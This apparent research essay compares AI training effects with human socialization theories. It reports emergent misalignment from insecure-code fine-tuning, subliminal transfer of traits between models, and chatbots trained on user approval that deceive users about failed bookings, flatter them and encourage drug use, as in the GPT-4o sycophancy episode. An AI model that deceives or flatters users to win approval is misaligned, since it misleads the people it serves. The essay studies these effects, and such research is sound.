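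The account comes with a rule for predicting what training will do. Given a prompt x and an answer y, ask what sort of character would say y in response to x, and expect training on that pair to make the Assistant more like that character. One can write the idea as Bayes' rule:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

The second-to-last term is how likely the character would be to give the answer, and the last term is how plausible the character was to begin with. Training adjusts weights in small steps and doesn't compute this formula, so the formula is only a guide to the direction in which the Assistant will change.

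Since post-training teaches that the Assistant is an AI, the account predicts that text about AI systems will shape it more than a similar amount of text about people. Some anecdotal evidence supports this. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded that. Marks and colleagues cite a more controlled case, in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

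Other observations suggest that the Assistant also draws on people. Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like a character is. The Assistant lay close to helpful human professionals, and the direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent such professionals. If an Assistant has a reference group in Harris's sense, that group may include human professionals such as consultants as much as fictional AIs such as HAL 9000.

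A direct test would train one model on stories about AI systems that resist temptation, and another on the same stories with human employees as the main characters. Tice and colleagues varied only the text about AI, so their results can't show that text about AI matters more than text about people. Marks and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that stories about bad AI make the finished assistant worse, but it found that effect only before post-training.

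The small effect of the fiction suggests that calling a character an AI may also link it too weakly to the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) makes the link much stronger by adding first-person comments from the desired assistant to the pretraining text.

### Insecure code and bad character

The best evidence for the persona account comes from an unintended effect of fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that the assistant answered with code containing a security hole, without warning about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for. It gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026)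 lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results.

The effect does not require code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with wrong answers in eight other fields, using 6,000 examples in each. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and measured misalignment rates between 17% and 35%, compared with less than 0.5% for the same models trained on good advice. In all of these studies another model graded the answers, and the usual test has only a handful of questions, so the rates are better for comparing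 models than for estimating how often a user would see such an answer.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, they trained the model on secure code, and it stayed well behaved. In the other, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. This model did not become broadly misaligned either. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained this way still write insecure code about as often as the misaligned ones.

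Bayes' rule can explain this result, but a simple frequency theory can't, because both models were trained on the same bad code the same number of times. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of the plausible characters are saboteurs, who slip a security hole into ordinary code half the time, while honest programmers do so by mistake 1% of the time. One insecure answer raises the probability of a saboteur from 2% to about 51%, and a second raises it to 98%. But if the user has asked for insecure code to show a class, saboteurs and honest programmers would both supply it, so the probability stays near 2%. The experiment's results fit this pattern.

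The proportion of bad examples still has some effect. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once about 75% of the code was insecure, or once about 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong.

Wang and colleagues studied what bad training changes inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They then looked for features that were more active in GPT-4o after the training than before. The most influential one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models less misaligned. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models trained to give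 bad answers.

Vetter and colleagues traced similar features in their four models to the kinds of web page that activate them most. Many of these pages were about villains, domination and manipulation, and they were often fan pages and opinion blogs. An AI assistant's bad behavior therefore seems to draw largely on writing about people, which again counts against a strong version of the claim that text about AI matters most.

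Training on documents about villains was not enough to make an assistant behave like one, though. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 of these web documents, each placed in the assistant's turn after a suitable question. The models mostly became incoherent, and misaligned answers never reached 5%. When they instead used new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents, misalignment rose to as much as 10% and the answers stayed coherent. Pairs based on random documents had a smaller effect, so the content mattered too. An example may have more effect when it sounds like something an assistant would say. But the second dataset differed from the first both in how its answers were structured and in being written by a model, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

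### Cast as a deviant

Labelling theory, which the sociologists Edwin Lemert and Howard Becker developed in the 1950s and 1960s, holds that the meaning of an act changes a person more than the act itself does. According to the theory, many teenagers steal something at some point and most of them stop. But a teenager who is caught and publicly treated as a thief may find that respectable friends and employers avoid him, come to see himself as a thief, and steal more.

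The evidence is mixed, partly because the teenagers who get caught may already have been the worst offenders. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino and colleagues, 2010) avoided this problem by pooling 29 experiments that randomly assigned 7,304 young people either to formal processing in the juvenile justice system or to a caution or referral to services. Formal processing did not reduce later offending on average, and may have increased it slightly. Labelling theory predicts this result, but a court case, besides labelling teenagers, also takes up their time and introduces them to others in trouble.

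Emergent misalignment resembles this in two ways. The same code had different effects depending on what it implied about the coder, and the change spread to behavior unrelated to code. A boy who decides he is a thief may likewise start lying and skipping school.

The rest of the theory fits badly. Nobody called Betley and colleagues' models deviant or shunned them, and the models had no reputation to lose. Training on examples of the assistant's own conduct produced the whole effect. That is closer to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, in which people infer their attitudes by observing what they do. An explicit label can even have the opposite effect. In inoculation prompting, developers call the model evil in the instructions attached to each bad example, and the trained model is less misaligned on ordinary tests.

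Models resemble people more closely in how much their bad character depends on the setting. Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained to provide insecure code for legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the request mentioned preparing class materials, as the training examples had. GPT-4o barely showed the effect. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous. All the poisonous recipes were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 9% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. People can also be polite at work and brutal among friends, though a cue as incidental as a fishing trip rarely makes them behave badly.

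### Learning which sources to believe

A model can treat an encyclopedia differently from an anonymous forum only if it has learned to. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training teaches this. They gave random aliases to many of 4,000 famous people. Some training documents began with a tag, a random string of letters, and linked an alias to a name, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Other documents contained questions and answers about the alias, such as what xyz did (queen).

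Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the other never did. For example, a definition might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers had abc living in the United Kingdom. In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, without any questions. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had come with the reliable tag, and the difference held up across 20 repetitions.

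The effect was small, but nothing in the second stage rewarded it. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, yet it used one kind more when answering questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the earlier training changed how the model learned from later text. The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size, perhaps only because larger models had learned more about Socrates.

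One result complicates the comparison with children. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a new tag worked best, followed by those with the reliable tag and then those with the unreliable one. This looks more like learning to distrust a bad source than learning to trust a good one, which would fit what Koenig and Jaswal found. But a tag that had always marked correct definitions should not do worse than a new one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they can't explain why it did.

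This is one way Sutherland's "intensity", the prestige of an influence, could affect a model. But the experiment was a toy one about facts, with a source that was either always right or always wrong. Moral claims are harder to check, because later documents usually don't show whether they were correct. A model might still learn to rely on sources that are accurate about other things, and adopt their values along with their facts.

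### Context and weights

A model can also adjust to a source within a single conversation, without any training. Write the probability of an answer y as

π(y | c; θ)

where c is the text the model has in front of it and θ is its weights. A conversation changes c, and the effect disappears when the conversation ends unless someone saves the text. Training changes θ, which affects every later conversation with every user. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried both. When they put the definitions in the prompt, the model used them, but this did not change how it learned from anything afterwards.

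Within a conversation, models do respond to how accurate a source has been. Guan gave six models a log of river forecasts in which one villager had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. All six rated a new forecast as more credible when it came from the better forecaster, by 16 to 41 points on a 100-point scale. For five of them, much of this advantage carried over to claims about hidden natural causes, such as the claim that conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever. Almost none of it carried over to claims that spirits were the cause.

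Models are less careful when the prompt gives a source's track record only as a number. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models, sensibly, follow a source more often as its stated accuracy rises. But the size of this effect varies a lot between models. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma followed a wrong hint 1.3% of the time when the prompt described its source as 20% reliable and 58.6% of the time when it said 90%, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that two models moved toward a source's answer even when the prompt said the source was never right, a case the four-year-olds in Pasquini's study would probably have handled better. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model kept an untrustworthy source entirely out of its summaries, despite instructions to ignore it.

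Longer exposure can change more than a single answer. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted a lot after debate and persuasion, while Claude Sonnet 4 was more affected by reading and research. The models' stated beliefs and behavior often shifted by different amounts. None of this is internalization in Kelman's sense, because the influence lasts only while the text is in the model's context.

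### Other models as peers

If an AI assistant has peers, other AI assistants are the obvious candidates. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and gave researchers a chance to observe them interacting. The agents are programs that use a language model to act on their own. They post, comment and vote in topical communities, and people can only watch.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied the site when it had about 2.6 million registered agents. They define AI socialization as change in an agent's observable behavior that results from sustained interaction in an AI-only society, not from outside events or drift that would have happened anyway. This is a weaker standard than moral socialization, because an agent could meet it by picking up slang.

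Even so, Li, Li and Zhou found little of it. To see whether the agents were converging, they turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared posts from different days. The daily average soon hardly changed, but individual posts stayed about as different from one another as before. New phrases kept appearing and old ones dropping out. Individual agents barely responded to votes or to the agents they talked with, and no agent stayed influential for long. They conclude that how an agent behaves over time depends mainly on its underlying model or its initial instructions.

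Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *MoltNet*, using data on 148,000 agents from the site's first month. Of 189 communities with enough posts to analyze, 69% had at least one recognizable type of post that looked like a local norm. When posts from a token-trading scheme flooded the site, agents objected to the scheme in 305 of the 886 posts that discussed it in unrelated communities. Agents also posted more after their most popular post, and those later posts had less to do with the interests in their profiles.

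The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Feng and colleagues mostly show that posts within a community are alike and that agents object to spam, and both could be true even if no agent had changed. Agents that run on the same few models, with similar instructions, might write similar posts from their first day. The finding about popular posts is closer to evidence of influence, but it depends on counting how many of an agent's posts came after its most popular one. An agent whose early posts drew the most votes, perhaps because the site was new and busy, would count as responsive even if it had ignored the votes.

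The site was also a poor place to form friendships. About two thirds of posts got no comments, and only 0.5% of conversations reached a reply to a reply. More fundamentally, taking part in Moltbook doesn't change the weights of the models behind the agents, although an agent can keep notes and reread them later. Moltbook therefore provides evidence about adaptation through context, but very little about what would happen if developers trained models on the conversations.

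Experiments that train one model on another's output have produced a result with no clear human counterpart. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on what was left. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. They call this subliminal learning, and found that misalignment passed from model to model in the same way.

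It worked only when the two models shared a base or had very similar ones, and there is a mathematical reason to expect that. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights and that acquiring a trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J describes how the output changes as the weights change. A small training step toward the teacher's output, with step size η, moves the student's weights by

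s = η JᵀJd

and therefore

s · d = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves toward it, whatever the input is about. If the two models had different starting weights, d would have no particular meaning for the student. The proof assumes that the teacher got its trait from training, so it doesn't strictly cover the owl-loving teacher, which got its preference from a prompt.

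A model that merely saw the numbers in its prompt showed no such effect. Training on them changed the model's weights, even though neither a person nor a model could recognize the trait in them. A child can't pick up a classmate's love of owls from her arithmetic homework. Harris's theory doesn't explain this effect either, because it depends on the models' common ancestry and not on which group the learner identifies with. Developers often train new models on text from older ones in the same family, and removing every objectionable sentence from that text may not remove the older models' traits.

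## What does a model learn when users' approval is the reward?

Users who rate a model's answers can teach it things they never meant to. Psychologists have studied this kind of unintended teaching between teenage friends and between parents and small children.

### Laughter and tantrums

*Adolescent Friendship as a Dynamic System* (Dishion, Nelson and colleagues, 2004) describes laboratory sessions from the Oregon Youth Study, which followed boys from a high-crime area. At 14, 16 and 18, each boy came in with the friend he spent most time with. Researchers filmed each pair for 25 minutes as they planned an activity and discussed problems they were having with parents and peers. Coders then labelled the talk as rule-breaking or normative. Talk about drugs counted as rule-breaking if the boys were discussing their own use, but not if they were discussing the dangers. Coders also noted whether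 the listener laughed or paused.

The psychologist Thomas Dishion saw a process on such tapes that he called deviancy training. One boy mentions something he stole, and his friend laughs. Then the first boy adds to the story, or the friend tells one of his own, and that gets a laugh too. Over time the pair talk more about breaking rules, because that is how they have fun together.

*Deviancy training in male adolescent friendships*, a 1996 analysis of 186 boys aged 13 and 14, found this pattern in pairs where police had arrested both boys. If police had arrested only one boy or neither, laughter went with normative talk instead. Boys whose conversations showed more deviancy training reported larger increases in delinquency over the next two years, even after the researchers controlled for earlier delinquency.

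The boys' talk also fitted the matching law, a rule from research on learning in animals:

rule-breaking talk / all talk = laughs after rule-breaking talk / all laughs

Under the matching law, if 60% of a friend's laughs follow rule-breaking talk, about 60% of the talk should be rule-breaking. The antisocial boys did not reward normative talk, as Dishion and colleagues point out, so even a few laughs at stories about theft would make up most of the laughter. But matching on its own is weak evidence that laughter shaped the talk, because a friend who laughed at random would also laugh most often at whatever the pair talked about most. The two-year follow-up is better evidence that the laughter had an effect, though it is still a correlation, and the boys had chosen each other as friends.

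The 2004 analysis followed 206 boys to the age of 24 or 25 and measured how predictable each pair's conversations were. The boys most likely to remain antisocial as adults had conversations that were both predictable and full of deviant talk. These pairs mostly talked at length, with an occasional laugh, so their shared interest in the subject may have mattered as much as any single reaction.

Dishion's model draws on Gerald Patterson's earlier work on families (Moore, Tam and Allen, 2024, *When Being Bad Feels Good*). Patterson described a coercion cycle, which *Adult Maltese Women's Understanding*, a study of domestic violence, sets out step by step. A parent tells a child off, and the child behaves worse. The parent gives up, and the outburst stops. The child learns that outbursts make demands go away, and the parent learns that giving in brings quiet, so both are more likely to do the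 same next time. Neither meant to train the other, and the parent was probably trying to teach the opposite. According to *Annual Research Review*, a survey of work on early conduct problems, theories in this tradition hold that such cycles can escalate and spread to the child's interactions with teachers and peers.

### Treating troubled teenagers together

If friends teach each other delinquency, a programme that brings troubled teenagers together could make their behaviour worse. Dishion came to suspect that a programme he had helped to run, the Adolescent Transitions Program, had done this. It offered group sessions to high-risk teenagers, to their parents, or to both. In 2001 Poulin, Dishion and Burraston reported that over three years the teenagers' groups had led to more smoking, by the teenagers' own account, and more delinquency, by their teachers'. The effect was strongest in teenagers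 who had not been very delinquent to begin with.

An earlier article, *When interventions harm* (1999), combined the programme's results with those of the Cambridge–Somerville Youth Study, which began in 1939 and gave boys mentoring, tutoring and other help. Thirty years after the study ended, the boys who had received help had worse outcomes than similar boys who had not, and the boys counsellors had sent to summer camp did especially badly.

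Weiss, Caron and colleagues re-examined this evidence in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth* (2005) and found it thin. ("Iatrogenic" harm is harm caused by treatment.) Several of the Transitions results were only marginally significant, and the researchers had added a second comparison group without random assignment. Breath tests for smoking showed an effect in the same direction as the teenagers' reports, but it was not significant. In the Cambridge–Somerville study, counsellors chose which boys went to camp and may have chosen those who were already doing badly. The camps were not full of high-risk boys, and evaluations at the end of treatment and some years later had found no harm.

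Weiss and colleagues pooled 66 studies of treatments for conduct problems, covering 115 treatment groups. Treatments that included a peer group had an average benefit of 0.79 standard deviations, compared with 0.68 for the others, and were less likely to have a negative effect (8% versus 12%). Only one of 18 tests gave any support to the idea that groups do harm, and that result was marginal. In that test, the risk of a negative effect from group treatment was highest at about age 11. The published studies showed signs that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished, but restricting the analysis to larger studies hardly changed the findings.

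Weiss and colleagues also accept that deviancy training happens among friends, but they doubt that therapy groups add enough of it to matter. A delinquent teenager spends perhaps an hour a week in therapy and many more hours with friends, so a few extra laughs in the session add little to the total.

Dishion then joined a study that compared the two formats directly, using Coping Power, a programme that teaches aggressive children to handle anger and solve social problems. The researchers randomly assigned 20 schools, with 360 children aged about ten, to deliver it to groups of six or to one child at a time. Lochman, Dishion and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence-based preventive intervention for preadolescent aggressive children*, found that children benefited from both formats over the first year. Those with poor self-regulation did better at school if seen individually.

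*Substance Use Outcomes from Two Formats of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention* (Lochman, Boxmeyer and colleagues, 2021) followed the same children for six years after the programme. The result depended on inhibitory control, which parents rated with questions such as whether the child could wait in line. Impulsive children, who had little inhibitory control, increased their use of alcohol, tobacco and other drugs more slowly after individual sessions than after group sessions, while the reverse was true of children with more control. Impulsive children in groups also did better if they joined in constructively, though the researchers had not assigned them to do so.

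The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show whether the group sessions made any child worse or only helped some children less. It suggests, though, that the original warning was too general. Other children's reactions seem to do the most damage to a child who has trouble with self-control, and a structured session with an adult in charge gives peers fewer chances to react. Lochman and colleagues note that in the Transitions groups, deviancy training during unstructured moments predicted later smoking.

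### How much a small reward can do

For a model, the effect of approval has a formula. Post-training gives each answer y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), a number that is higher for answers people like. Developers usually don't let the model chase this number freely, because a model that does so can drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model π, and look for the new model π′ that maximizes

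average reward − β × KL(π′ ‖ π)

KL measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how much that distance costs. The best solution has been known for some time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used it to build a method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes it as

π′(y | x) = π(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

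Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

Suppose a user shows a model a poor business plan. The model gives a flattering answer 5% of the time and a frank one 95% of the time. Users like the flattery a little better, so it earns 1 more unit of reward, and β is 0.2. The flattering answer's weight is multiplied by exp(1/0.2), or about 148, relative to the frank one:

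0.05 × 148 / (0.05 × 148 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89

The flattering answer has gone from 5% to about 89%. With β at 1, it would have reached only about 13%. But this setting gives less protection if developers train in rounds and measure drift each time from the latest version. After three such rounds, flattery would reach 51%.

This rule can favor the more approved topic more strongly than the matching law does. Suppose a boy and a model both start by splitting their talk evenly between two topics, and listeners approve of one topic 60% of the time and the other 40%. Matching predicts that the boy will settle at 60% on the first topic. If reward is simply the approval rate, the model will settle at 73% with β at 0.2 and at 98% with β at 0.05. A slight preference among users can therefore become a nearly fixed habit in the model, depending on the value of β, which users never see.

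The formula also keeps an answer with a probability of zero at zero, so reward can only strengthen something the model already does now and then. The limit is stricter in real training, because an answer has to turn up in the samples before anyone can reward it.

Whether approval favours flattery depends on what people prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested this on public reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer. They added a user's wrong guess to factual questions, then generated 64 answers to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average than the corrections.

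They then sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the rest. So training on approval doesn't make a model more sycophantic on every question, and on most of these questions the reward favoured the truth. But a model that agrees with a third of users' mistakes is still a poor adviser, and users can't easily tell when it is doing so.

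Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, a penalty subtracted from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the business-plan example, the right penalty would be exactly 1 unit, which would keep flattery at 5%. This remedy requires a program that can reliably detect agreement with a falsehood, which is hard when a user only hints at a view.

### Simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that training on user approval could lead to behavior well beyond flattery. They started with a small Llama model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. They then trained the model to make highly rated behavior more likely, and repeated the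 cycle with the updated model.

In one of the four settings, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to drugs, and liked being encouraged. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip, the booking tool failed, and users disliked hearing about the failure. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking. In the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

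Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of smoking and agreeing with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, changed in similar ways. The models did this without being told to deceive anyone. In the booking setting, users couldn't see the tool and were happier when the chatbot said the booking had succeeded.

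Williams and colleagues considered it unrealistic that every user of a therapy chatbot would reward bad advice, so they made only some users vulnerable. In the background notes, they described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. With just 2% of users vulnerable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the rest sensible advice. It did so even in versions where the notes didn't call anyone gullible. This happens because the formula applies to each prompt separately and the notes are part of the prompt, so good ratings from the 98% don't discourage bad advice to the 2%.

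The obvious precautions worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

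In Sutherland's theory, the excuses for a crime come before the crime. When Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The training had included no written reasoning and had rewarded only the advice, so the excuses seem to have resulted from the conduct. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

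The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would like. It shows what training on these users' ratings does to a model, but not how many real people would rate answers the same way. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which real people judged the answers. In that study, training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

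*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn "Love" reactions from real users. Users often gave these to friendly farewells, so the model began to say things like "bye, sending love!" The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when the reward had a moderate weight and to 2.8% when it had a heavy one. The model trained with the heavy weight sometimes said goodbye over and over.

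*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in commercial use, explains how users' approval can reward something other than a good answer. People tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. They rarely give one to a clarifying question, even when it leads to an answer they later approve. Approval rates also differed a lot between romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model could predict ratings well from the type of conversation without judging the quality of the answer. The developers concluded that the ratings were unsuitable as a direct reward, but kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

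A goodbye habit is much less serious than encouraging a drug habit and is easy to spot, but both arise because what people react to differs from what is good for them.

### Tay and GPT-4o

Tay, the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot, is a poor example of reward. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 to study how people converse, and gave it the casual speech of a young American. Microsoft's website for Tay said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports. Within a day Tay was posting abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it.

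Microsoft's Peter Lee apologized and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, which he didn't identify. Users had found that Tay would repeat whatever they typed after "repeat after me", and many people believed it also learned the phrases it repeated, according to PCWorld. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that some of the offensive posts were repetitions and others were Tay's own.

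Tay echoed its users, but Lee doesn't say whether their messages also changed its weights. The posts that nobody dictated could have come from a stored phrase or from its original training data, and neither possibility involves reward. Nothing in Lee's account suggests that Tay posted more abuse because users had approved of the earlier abuse, which deviancy training would require, so imitation would be a better description of what it did.

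GPT-4o is a much better case, because OpenAI did train the weights on users' ratings. The company finished rolling out an update to the model on April 25, 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, but left the weights as they were. On Monday it began replacing them with the previous version's weights.

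OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account in May, OpenAI said it thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, combined with changes involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each of these changes had looked useful on its own. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish a test with the ratings removed, so exactly how much the ratings contributed is unclear.

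The formula shows how an extra signal could do this without anyone wanting flattery. In an invented example, the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 below a frank one, users' ratings score it 1 above, β is 0.2, and the flattering answer starts with a probability of 5%. If the ratings make up a tenth of the total reward, the frank answer still scores higher overall, and the flattering answer's probability falls to about 1%. If they make up half, it rises to about 16%. The flattering answer scores higher once the ratings make up more than a third, so a developer who raised their weight gradually would see nothing alarming until then.

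OpenAI's checks before release also failed to catch the model's sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the checks tested for sycophancy, and a trial with a small number of users went well. That trial counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning those, so a model that had learned to please users would be expected to pass. OpenAI released it based on those results and later called that the wrong decision.

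### Approval without friendship

User feedback works by the same basic mechanism as peer influence. People react to what they enjoy, and the behavior that gets the reaction becomes more common. Dishion's boys made each other delinquent this way, and ChatGPT's users made it flattering, though neither group intended to. In both cases, it also matters how much reward a behavior gets relative to the alternatives. A boy talks more about breaking rules if his friend never laughs at anything else, and a model gives more final answers and asks fewer clarifying questions if users rate only the answers.

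Weiss and colleagues' objection about therapy groups applies less to models. Children spend an hour in group therapy and the rest of the week in other company, but developers can make user ratings a large part of the reward in post-training. The problem in the children's groups may have been small because they spent so little time there. The problem at OpenAI was large enough to be noticed within days.

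Patterson's cycle fits some conversations even better than Dishion's, with the model as the parent. A user objects to a correct answer, the model gives in, and the objections stop. If the user then leaves a good rating, training rewards the model for giving in. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement slightly more often when the user had challenged the model's first answer than when the user had suggested a wrong one. Users may also learn that pushing works, although training on their ratings changes only the model.

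The comparison is wrong about why people give the reward. Talk of rule-breaking gave Dishion's delinquent boys something in common, and a boy who laughs at a friend's story about stealing a car improves his standing with that friend. Users don't seek status with a model. They want a pleasant or useful answer, and most have nothing to gain from a model that encourages delinquency. Deviancy training therefore wrongly predicts what the model learns. User approval typically produces a model that agrees too readily, says warm goodbyes and hides bad news. Such a model encourages crime or drug use mainly with users who already want to hear that.

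A model trained on users' approval may resemble a waiter who works for tips more than a teenager with bad friends. The waiter learns from each table which remarks earn tips, though the diners take no interest in his character. But he can decide that some tips aren't worth lying for, and a model has no such choice during training. How much approval changes the model's behavior depends on its starting probabilities, on β, and on whatever else the developer rewards.

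## Does it matter which users give the feedback?

Differential association predicts that learners come to share the values of the people they associate with. If this applies to AI models, a model that learns from ratings should move toward the values of the people who rate it, and those people may differ from one model to the next. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans looked at answers from four AI systems and then chose which one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. If each company trained its model on its own users' ratings, the models could move apart politically.

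### Democratic and Republican raters

To test this, Törnberg and colleagues used opinion surveys from the Pew Research Center, which break answers down by party. They took the 500 training questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most and had a model write eight answers to each. Fifty simulated users, each a Democrat or a Republican, then judged the answers. Each user preferred the answer with the most support among real members of their party and rejected the one with the least. The researchers trained two copies of the model on these judgements by preference optimization. Democrats made up 90% of the raters for one copy and 10% for the other.

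On 160 new questions that also divided the parties, the two copies gave different answers 40.9% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B, averaged over five runs. Some of this difference may be chance, because the researchers never trained two copies on the same audience to measure how often their answers would differ. The direction of the difference is better evidence that the audience matters, because in all 15 pairs the copy with mostly Democratic raters chose answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

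The simulated raters were more uniform than real ones. If 55% of Democrats gave one answer in the survey and 45% gave another, every simulated Democrat preferred the first. In theory, though, even a small majority can have a large effect. If a share p of the raters prefer answer A to answer B, preference optimization carried through to its best solution multiplies the odds of A over B by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

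where β is again the weight on staying close to the original model. Törnberg and colleagues set β to 0.1, so a 90% majority would multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion and a 60% majority by about 58. Real training stops long before that. With one pass through the data instead of two, and a third of the learning rate, the copies differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. How far a model follows its raters therefore depends heavily on how hard its developer trains on their ratings.

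To check whether the drift also spread to other subjects, the researchers left out all the questions on one subject, such as economic policy, trained on the rest, and tested on the omitted subject. The Qwen copies still differed on 34% to 40% of questions, depending on the wording of the prompt, and mostly kept their political lean. Mistral's lean carried over reliably only to economic policy and welfare. The GPT-OSS copies also differed, but often not in a consistent political direction. Qwen may have inferred something like a partisan character from the ratings, as the persona account predicts, but the results for the other two models support that reading much less.

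A further test, on the even smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, suggests a remedy. Törnberg and colleagues replaced a growing share of each copy's raters with simulated users drawn from the whole survey population:

| Share of raters from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

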